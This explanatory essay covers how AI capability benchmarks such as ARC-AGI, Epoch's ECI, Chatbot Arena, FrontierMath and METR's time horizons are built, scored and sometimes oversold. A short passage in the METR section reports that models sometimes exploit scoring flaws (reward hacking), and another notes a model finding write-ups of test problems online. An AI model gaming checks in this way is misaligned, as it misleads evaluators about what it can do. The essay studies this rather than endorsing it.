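The second point invalidates the results for the puzzles it concerns. The first explains the failures on the tallest towers but probably not those on shorter ones. Models were already failing at around ten disks, which take 1,023 moves to solve. At ten tokens per move, a full solution would be about 10,000 tokens long, well under the models' limit of 64,000.

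Small slips better explain those earlier failures. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time completes 1,023 moves without an error only 36% of the time. At 99% per move, its chance is about one in 30,000. A low rate of random error can therefore look like a sudden collapse in ability. Even so, a person who knows the rule and has a pencil can usually notice and correct a slip, which these models often couldn't do.

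Current models can solve far longer puzzles. OpenAI mentioned in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. In September 2026 its successor, GPT-6 Astra, solved nearly all of a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, usually in fewer moves than people needed. These results are hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on the length of problems that language models can reason through.

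### Practice on automatically graded tasks

Reasoning models improve through reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem many times, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the reasoning behind the successful ones more likely. This works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Benchmark makers also prefer tasks that a program can check, so benchmarks tend to resemble the training problems.

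A developer can also train a model for a particular test without seeing any of its private questions. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) described a repeated cycle in which the developer asks a model to invent and solve tasks like the public examples, checks the solutions with a program, and trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of invented tasks, most of the private questions will resemble tasks the model has already practiced. The usual checks for contamination would not detect this, because no question has leaked.

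Practice of this kind can produce real skill, as it does for a programmer who has fixed thousands of bugs. The score misleads only when people treat it as evidence of general ability, which the ARC Prize Foundation thinks happens often. It argues that today's models reason well only in areas where they have plenty of knowledge and training can supply exact feedback, whereas people can reason about things they know little about.

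### ARC-AGI, a test meant to resist practice

The foundation runs a series of tests started by the AI researcher François Chollet, who proposed in 2019 that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently. In each task of the first version, ARC-AGI-1, the test-taker sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The tasks require no language and no knowledge beyond basic ideas such as objects and symmetry. Every task has its own rule, and official scores come from private tasks.

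The test held out for five years, but each later version fell faster than the one before:

| Version | Launch | Early scores | Best score by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020); 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98.5% (several models) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (winner of the 2025 competition) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

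The November figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, the official list of scores.

The first breakthrough came in December 2024, when a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 with six attempts per task and 87.5% with 1,024. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the first result cost about $26 per task and the second $4,560, while a person would do a task for about $5. OpenAI had trained the model on three-quarters of the public training tasks. The rules allowed this, but ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it couldn't tell how much the training had helped. The price soon fell sharply, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the results, lists a score of 84.7% by Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview at 17 cents per task.

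ARC-AGI-2 still uses grids but combines several rules in one task, so an average task takes a person about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24% at 20 cents per task. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro later scored 54.2% at $15.72 per task, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% in June 2026.

The ARC Prize Foundation believes that developers had practiced for both of these versions, deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt contained grids of numbers but didn't name the test or say that the numbers stood for colors. The model's reasoning still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)," matching ARC-AGI's color code. The model had evidently been trained on many such tasks, though this doesn't show how many points its familiarity with the format added.

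Small specialized systems provide better evidence that practice can produce a high score without general ability. In the 2026 competition, a model with only 76 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, as Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*. Claude Opus 4.5, a general-purpose model that is certainly far larger, scored a similar 37.6%, though on a different set of tasks. The winning entry scored 91.25% on private tasks. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry that scored 87.22% with an open language model on four modest graphics processors. It needed many engineering tricks that people had to devise for this test.

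### The third version

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grid puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can choose from a few actions, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them could finish. The private games are harder than the 25 public ones and work differently, so practice on the public games should help less on the private ones.

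Models score higher when they finish levels in fewer actions. If a strong human player finishes a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model earns (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a small bonus for beating the human. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more than early ones. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored about 48% on the public games, so 100% is well above ordinary human performance.

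When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 was still at 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on July 9, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on July 24, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on September 2.

Part of this jump came from a change in the scaffold. OpenAI found that ARC Prize's software had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. Older moves also dropped out of its view. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized long histories, as its own products do, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. The Decoder reported that Chollet accepted such settings as long as they were not made for the test, were open to all customers, and were clearly reported along with costs. Opus 5 scored 30.2%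 on the harder private games, so it was unfair of the article to treat the 38.3% as a win over Opus 5.

ARC Prize now publishes results for both scaffolds. Its analysis *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with OpenAI's settings. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* ("harness" is another word for scaffold) pointed out that people were comparing the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard scaffold. The correction is fair, but scores from the standard scaffold alone still show most of the progress. The best score rose from 0.5% in March to 62.7% in September and, by Faisal's account, to 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 by the end of the year.

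Astra also learned the games quickly. Using OpenAI's settings, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. Chollet's team had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. However, the 99.9% run cost roughly $340 per game, compared with $13 to $18 for a human tester.

These results count against the claim that models can do only what they have practiced, but they don't refute it. Outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI and its rivals trained their models on thousands of invented games. Even then, the private games would have had unfamiliar rules, so the practice must at least have taught the models something general about exploring a new game. ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress toward generalization but did not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which real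 life often lacks. It plans to launch a fourth version in early 2027 to test whether models can come up with new ideas.

### Scores that rise together

The best reply to the skeptics is that models which do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even in quite different subjects. If each score reflected only narrow practice, one would expect each model to be strong in a few areas and weak elsewhere.

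Epoch AI's combined score, the ECI, depends on this pattern. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explained the method, which assigns one ability to each model and one difficulty to each benchmark. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*A* − *D*)))

where *A* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once.

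Suppose two benchmarks both have *s* = 1, and the first has a difficulty of 0. An older model scores 88% on the first and 50% on the second. The formula gives 88% when ability is 2 points above difficulty, so the model's ability is 2. A score of 50% means that ability equals difficulty, so the second benchmark's difficulty is also 2. A newer model has taken only the second benchmark and scored 88%, so its ability is 4. The formula predicts that it would score 98% on the first benchmark, only ten percentage points more than the older model, even though its ability is 2 points higher. The index can therefore track progress after a benchmark becomes saturated.

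Suppose a third model scores 50% on both benchmarks. The first score implies an ability of 0 and the second an ability of 2. The best compromise is 1, which predicts 73% on the first benchmark and 27% on the second. This model is unusually good at the harder benchmark and unusually bad at the easier one, but a single number can't express that. The method assumes that one ability is enough to explain the scores, so it can't by itself prove that models have a single general ability.

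Epoch AI then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). Ho and colleagues found that the ability of new models, measured on this kind of scale, had risen in a roughly straight line over time, even though the calculation doesn't use dates.

A single ability score per model fits the data well. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares the ECI with its own measure, built from a different set of benchmarks. Across 118 model versions, the correlation was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. The fit to individual benchmarks is looser. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) uses a similar formula and reports a typical error that means a model expected to score 50% would usually score between 39% and 61%.

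### What the correlation could mean

A strong correlation between test scores doesn't prove that they reflect a general ability. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with reading skill because both increase with age. Newer AI models likewise have more computing power, more data and better training than older ones, so almost any two scores will rise together over a few years. A test of whether one ability lies behind both scores would compare equally advanced models.

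Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both scored 96.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI, and they were close on the second, with 83.9% and 81.7%. On the third, Sonnet scored 72.4% and Inkling 2.6%. Inkling may have had a less helpful scaffold, which would account for some of the gap. But two models that score almost the same on one kind of puzzle can evidently score very differently on another, even when the same organization designed both tests to measure the same thing.

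Shared training could also explain why scores on different benchmarks rise together. The big laboratories all train their models on mathematics, programming and office-style tasks, and they all report scores on the same benchmarks. Their models would then improve on all of these together even if each skill were separate. A new kind of test should distinguish the two explanations, because general ability would carry over to it at the first attempt and separate skills would not.

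By this standard, the evidence from early 2026 favored the skeptics. The models tested on ARC-AGI-3 at launch were already good at mathematics and programming, but they scored almost nothing on games that untrained people could finish. The ECI's formula can fit such a result by giving the new test a very high difficulty, but that number would measure how hard the test is for AI models rather than for people. The poor scaffold also lowered those early scores, though probably not by enough to change this conclusion.

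Later evidence, however, shows that skill at tests is quite useful outside them, at least in subjects close to the training. OpenAI cites a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomized challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game that came out after the model's training data ended. The first *Slay the Spire* was popular and well documented, so the sequel was not entirely new to the model. AI also solved open mathematical problems in the autumn, which is stronger evidence because training on problems with known answers carried over to problems with no known answer.

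The ECI can't show how far this ability extends beyond the subjects it tests. Its benchmarks cover programming, mathematics, knowledge, writing and tasks for AI agents, and a program can check the results in most of them. Even a perfect correlation among such tests would reveal little about work whose quality only an experienced person can judge.

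## How companies choose what to test and report

Many of the scores people cite come from AI companies, which choose what to publish. A company can run a sound test and still mislead readers by publishing only the results that favor its model. This selective reporting has distorted some rankings, and it hides how often a model fails for each success announced. However, picking the best score usually adds only a few points through luck, and whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on which results a company reports.

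### Benchmarks, attempts and scaffolds

A company can leave out the benchmarks on which its model did badly. Suppose it compares its model with an equally good rival on 20 benchmarks, and each score has a typical error of 2 points. Its model will come out ahead on about ten of them by chance. If the company publishes only those results, its model will appear to lead by an average of about 2.3 points.

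The number of attempts can matter far more. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time and the company counts any success in five attempts, the expected score is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. This is a fair measure when users can tell which attempt worked, for example by running software tests. Otherwise, they can expect a correct answer 30% of the time.

Companies also choose the scaffold, and that choice changed GPT-6 Astra's score on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 99.9%. Readers can allow for such choices if the company describes them, but not for tests the company never mentions.

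### Picking the best of many

Developers usually finish training with several variants of a model and have to choose one. Suppose a developer has 20 variants with the same true score of 70%, and the test has a measurement error of 2 points, so about two-thirds of results fall between 68% and 72%. If the developer publishes only the highest result, it will be 73.7% on average, which is 3.7 points above the true score.

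If the errors follow a bell curve, the expected exaggeration is the measurement error multiplied by a number that depends on how many variants there are. For 20 variants that number is about 1.87, and 1.87 × 2 = 3.7. It grows slowly:

| Equally good variants tested | Expected exaggeration with an error of 2 points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 4.5 |
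| 100 | 5.0 |

Real variants differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. If true scores vary as much as the errors do, the best of 20 results will be about 5.3 points above average, and half of that lead will be real. A second test with new questions removes the other half, because the winner is no more likely than any other variant to be lucky again.

Picking the best variant, like memorized answers, creates a false rise in scores only while its effect is growing, which happens when companies test more variants or measurement error increases. In this example, even going from one variant to 100 would add only five points, far less than the 66-point rise on Humanity's Last Exam.

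### Private tests at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site calculates scores from the votes, allowing for the strength of each model's opponents. A lead of 100 points means visitors prefer the higher-ranked model about 64% of the time.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million of these contests. They found that the Arena let some companies test many unreleased variants under false names and publish a score only for the one they released. Between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had ten private variants, and academic laboratories had none. Several of the researchers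 disclosed that they work at Cohere, whose models compete in the Arena.

Singh and colleagues disagree with Arena, the company that runs the site, about how much Meta could have gained. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found that testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, but a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for only ten variants. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink toward zero as new votes came in.

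Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly pointed out that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise, but a developer who picks the best of many scores benefits from this noise. The margins were about 20 points either way. If they are the usual 95% margins, the typical error was about 10 points, and the best of 27 equal variants would look about 20 points better than it was. Visitors would prefer a model with a real 20-point lead only 53% of the time, but a lead of that size would be enough to pass several rivals.

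Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality. Arena argues that one purpose of a good benchmark is to help developers find their best model, but the version that wins the most votes may just suit the tastes of Arena's visitors. Singh and colleagues trained a model on prompts and answers from the site, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its performance on other tasks improved little. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result does not show how human voters would respond.

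Arena also denied favoring large companies. It said that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that anyone could submit variants as capacity allowed, and that Cohere itself had tested nine since January 2025. It promised that when a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. This would remove most of the luck from the published score. But the programmer and blogger Simon Willison said that Arena's first response had avoided his main concern, that companies could still hide the scores of all the variants they rejected.

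### Who owned FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. A month later OpenAI said that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with 2% for earlier models. The public learned only after OpenAI's announcement that the company had paid for the benchmark.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned. It had the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still preparing. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only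 shortly before OpenAI presented o3. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying. Epoch AI admitted that it should have told them more and promised to disclose funding and access from the start in future.

None of this shows that OpenAI cheated, and its staff denied using the problems to develop o3. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's report but said Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on the 50 held-back problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. A developer with access to a test can benefit without training on the answers, by scoring many variants of a model on the test and keeping the best one.

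The 50 problems could reveal only gross cheating. A model with a true score of 25% could easily score 19% or 31% on so few problems. Its score on the other 250 would have to be about 13 points higher than on these 50 before the difference was clearly more than luck.

### About 4,000 problems and 372 results

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems in mathematics. The next day, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that the company had not explained its procedure and that "we know nothing about the failure rate." Calculating that rate requires the number of problems attempted, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put at about 4,000.

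The model therefore made progress on 372 problems, about 9% of those attempted. By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 (about 234 problems, or 6% of those attempted) and to have solved special cases of another 27%. The number of manuscripts is a poor measure of success because there are almost twice as many manuscripts as problems, and some depend on others. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. Leech and colleagues add that 14 more needed repairs, which they consider normal in advanced mathematics.

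About 45% of the papers came with Lean code that a computer can check, and the three withdrawn papers were not among them. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, warns readers to check what the code proves. For about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and the blog's author thinks the company published before all the code was finished.

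A correct proof is correct even if the model failed on ten other problems first, so a low success rate does not weaken it. Picking the best of 20 scores does weaken a score, because the highest is partly luck. The model's successes also include important problems. Leech and colleagues count 90 from a list of the 500 most important in mathematics, though AI models compiled that list. Still, with a 9% success rate, a mathematician who gives the model an open problem should usually expect it to fail.

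Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000, not counting failed attempts. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the total was about 11 times higher, or $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem that yielded a result. That is still cheap for a problem that experts had failed to solve.

OpenAI had disclosed less in August, when it released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The company described the ten results as a selection and said finding them cost roughly $2,000 in tokens. Willison (2026) noticed that it did not say how often it had spent similar amounts without finding a solution. A mathematics account on Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026), passed on a rumor that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems, which would mean a success rate of 2%. Leech and colleagues mention a 45% success rate from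 an earlier OpenAI announcement. These rates can't show whether the models improved, because a company can raise its rate by choosing easier problems.

The October results left less room for hidden retries. OpenAI said that most of them came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). But the company published the prompts for only ten proofs, and it acknowledged that one of the most important results, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, did not come from its standard procedure.

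Outsiders can establish how many problems an AI system was tested on by choosing the problems in advance. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians did this with First Proof, a set of ten research problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says the company ran an internal model on all ten. Its researchers used feedback from experts, although the rules barred human mathematical help. For a second round, the organizers tested and graded four AI systems themselves. Epoch AI has a longer-running list of open problems that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. Its *FrontierMath* explains that earlier AI solutions were hard to judge because nobody knew how important the problems were or how hard people had worked on them.

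### Whether companies oversold their results

In their September 2026 article, Gebru and Bender argued that experts who examined AI companies' claims about mathematics and hacking repeatedly found much less than the companies had advertised. They also objected to phrases such as "rogue model," which in their view make a product sound powerful and shift blame for its behavior away from the company that made it.

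Companies have oversold some results. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to several unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found solutions that other people had already published. Weil deleted the post after a backlash. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* mentioned this in May 2026, when OpenAI announced another Erdős result.

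This time OpenAI's model had produced a new result, disproving a geometry conjecture that Erdős had proposed 80 years earlier. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* quotes Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician, who wrote that no earlier AI proof had come close to its standard. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it the only interesting result that AI had so far produced autonomously. OpenAI had asked both men for their views, so they were not entirely independent, but Litt's remark also implied criticism of AI's earlier autonomous results.

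People with no reason to help OpenAI were also impressed by the August results. One result concerned quantum parallel repetition, which the computer scientist Henry Yuen had studied for a couple of years as a graduate student. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) described mixed feelings but had no doubt that the problems mattered. Alpöge, who works for OpenAI's rival Anthropic, said that a public Claude model had reproduced about half of the ten results within 24 hours without internet access (eWeek, *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*). This made OpenAI's model look less special, but it also made the results harder to dismiss as a publicity trick.

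The most telling evidence comes from critics of the companies. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published eleven days before Gebru and Bender's article, contains a declaration signed by Tao and 24 other Fields medalists. The signatories condemned the way AI companies were pursuing famous problems, but accepted that language models could now "solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics." The claim that the mathematics was mostly hype was therefore already wrong in September, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November was further evidence against it.

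Correct results can still be of limited use to people. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), written the day after the October release, called the release day one of the biggest in mathematical history but added that humans apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. One proof was of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. It came with a Lean certificate, yet an expert who had worked on the conjecture for years could not read the paper without AI help.

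Gebru and Bender have a stronger argument about hacking. A break-in at a poorly protected company shows little about what a model could do against good defenses, and AI companies that report break-ins rarely say how many attempts failed. Their complaint about blame does not depend on the models being weak, and if anything it matters more if the models are as capable as the AI companies say.

### Independent testers

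Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and METR take many of these choices away from developers. Artificial Analysis runs one set of tests on dozens of models, so a developer can't drop a test from the index because its model did badly. Epoch AI publishes its own evaluations, and METR chooses its own tasks. All three still depend on developers in some ways.

Limited access is the most obvious obstacle to outside testing. When Epoch AI examined xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, the stronger version, Grok 4 Heavy, was available only through a website, not through software that allowed automated tests. The model also tended to search the web, where it often found write-ups of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*. Outsiders have no access to many internal models. They could check the proofs OpenAI released in October, but they couldn't give OpenAI's model the same 4,000 problems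 and count its successes.

A company that grants early access may want a say in what the evaluator publishes. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of a METR report in November 2026. Evaluators can also depend on companies for money. After the FrontierMath dispute, Epoch AI said that OpenAI had commissioned even harder problems from it. An evaluator that needs a company's money or cooperation has a reason to avoid offending that company, even if the evaluator never changes a score.

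No reliable figure exists for how often independent scores match those of the companies. The two sides often test different versions of a model or use different settings, and only mismatches make news. When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of FrontierMath, not the 25% OpenAI had reported. OpenAI had used a different version of the model with more computing power, and the set of problems had also changed. That 15-point gap is much larger than the few points a developer can gain by picking the luckiest of 20 variants, so readers who compare scores should check the test conditions first.

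## How METR calculates a time horizon

To calculate a 50% time horizon, METR chooses tasks, times skilled people on them, runs each model on every task several times, and fits a curve relating the model's success to task length. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon of the best models has doubled every three to seven months, depending on which tasks and years METR includes. This growth rate is better established than the horizon of any single model.

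### Choosing the tasks

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with a suite of 170 tasks, now called TH1. They combined three sets:

| Task set | Tasks | Human time | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps in a programmer's work |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Varied software tasks |
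| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Difficult engineering tasks from machine-learning research |

METR wrote the very short SWAA tasks so that it could also measure models from before 2023. In one of them, the test-taker picks out which of four files is a shell script, a list of commands for a computer to run. A person needs about three seconds to choose the right answer, "run.sh." An HCAST task of medium length takes 56 minutes. The test-taker gets example files in two data formats, infers the rules for converting one into the other, and writes a program to do the conversion. In a long task, rated at eight hours, the test-taker speeds up a program that tries out trades on past market data. The new version must use custom code for graphics chips, keep all the old functions and aim to run 30 times faster.

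A program scores every task. METR keeps most of the tasks private, which reduces the risk of contamination. In a note on sources of error, METR (2026) said that about 15% of the tasks are public.

Many of the tasks belong to families of similar tasks, and a large family could dominate the result. To prevent this, Kwa and colleagues divided the weight of each task by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of nine therefore counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

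### Timing people

METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as quickly as they could. These professionals averaged about five years of relevant experience and generally worked with the same instructions and tools as the models. For TH1, they made over 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Nearly half of their attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks failed (272 of 558).

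METR calculates a task's human time as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only. This gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. METR assigns every RE-Bench task a fixed time of eight hours.

Some human times are estimates. In TH1, METR's researchers estimated the times for 21 HCAST tasks that had no usable human attempts. In the next suite, TH1.1, 29% of the tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time, according to Nguyen and Fithian. Critics dispute both the measured and the estimated times.

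The people METR timed were also new to the code they worked on, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer. METR says someone who already knew the project would probably need less time.

### Running the models

Before the main test, METR tries a new model on a small, separate set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model six times on each test task, with limits on time and the amount of text. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task.

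METR counts each run as a success or a failure. For tasks that produce a numerical score, it counts a run as a success if the score reaches a threshold that represents human performance. For HCAST, the threshold is the target score that the human workers were also trying to reach. For RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

A model sometimes exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for such runs with keyword searches, language models and manual checks, and several people review suspicious runs before it finalizes the scores. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

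### Fitting the curve

The method depends on human time being a good guide to how hard a task is for AI. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rates. METR uses this relationship to fit a separate curve for each model:

log-odds of success = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. They are zero when success and failure are equally likely, positive when success is more likely, and negative when failure is more likely. The human time *t* is in minutes, so *α* is the log-odds on a one-minute task, and *β* is how much the log-odds fall each time *t* doubles. METR uses the values of *α* and *β* that best match the model's successes and failures.

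At the 50% horizon, the log-odds are zero. That means *α* = *β* log₂(*t*), so the horizon is

*t* = 2^(*α*/*β*)

Claude Opus 4.5, for example, has a 50% horizon of 320 minutes on TH1.1. Suppose its *β* is 0.6. Since log₂(320) is about 8.32, *α* is 0.6 × 8.32, or about 4.99. To find the 80% horizon, set the log-odds to ln(0.8/0.2), which is about 1.39. The task must then be shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/0.6), or about 5, which gives an 80% horizon of about 65 minutes. The same curve predicts the model's success at other lengths:

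| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 86% |
| 80 minutes | 77% |
| 160 minutes | 65% |
| 320 minutes | 50% |
| 640 minutes (10.7 hours) | 35% |
| 1,280 minutes (21.3 hours) | 23% |

At the task length where a model's predicted success rate is 50%, its success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on TH1. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

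### Human time and running time

The 320 minutes in the example refer to how long a human would take. Models that succeed are typically several times faster, partly because they look up less and often write a piece of code in one go. METR does not publish the models' exact running times, which depend heavily on the setup and on the company running the model.

A model cannot lengthen its horizon by doing many short tasks in a row. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could solve them at once. In a typical long task, each step depends on the one before. A programmer debugging a complex system, for example, may find that each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only in light of earlier attempts.

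### From horizons to a doubling time

METR plots the horizon of each leading model against the date on which its developer announced it. If the horizon doubles at regular intervals, its logarithm rises in a straight line, so METR fits one:

log₂(horizon) = *a* + *b* × date

With dates in days, *b* is the number of doublings per day, and the doubling time is 1/*b*. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR does not use release dates to calculate the horizons themselves. The method therefore does not build in exponential growth, and the trend could have been flat.

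The first and last models in the study by Kwa and colleagues allow a rough check of the doubling time. GPT-2, announced in February 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. That 3,300-fold increase is 11.7 doublings in 74 months, or one every 6.3 months. The line through all the leading models gives a slightly longer doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, because o3 was above the trend.

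The 95% confidence interval for the 207-day doubling time is 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues calculated it with a bootstrap, which shows how much a result depends on the particular data. They redrew the task families, tasks and runs at random 10,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated the doubling time for each draw. The interval contains the middle 95% of the results.

Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the doubling time than in any single horizon. If their tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too long, but the slope of the trend line will hardly change. Even if all the horizons were ten times too long, models would reach any given horizon only 3.3 doublings later than the trend line predicts, or a little under two years at 207 days per doubling.

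These intervals don't account for uncertainty in the human times. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included that uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizon intervals became 14% wider.

### The second suite

In January 2026, METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, it added 73 HCAST tasks and removed 15 tasks, bringing the total to 228. It also revised 53 tasks. Most of the removals and revisions were because tasks were confusing, had scoring errors or were easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31.

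The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it used their old horizons in both calculations. The recent trend became steeper:

| Period | Suite | Doubling time | 95% confidence interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | TH1 | 196 days | 162–223 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2019 | TH1.1, with TH1 for the oldest models | 196 days | Not given | 3.6-fold |
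| Since 2023 | TH1 | 165 days | 129–211 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | TH1.1 | 131 days | 107–161 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | TH1 | 109 days | Not given | 10-fold |
| Since 2024 | TH1.1 | 89 days | Not given | 17-fold |

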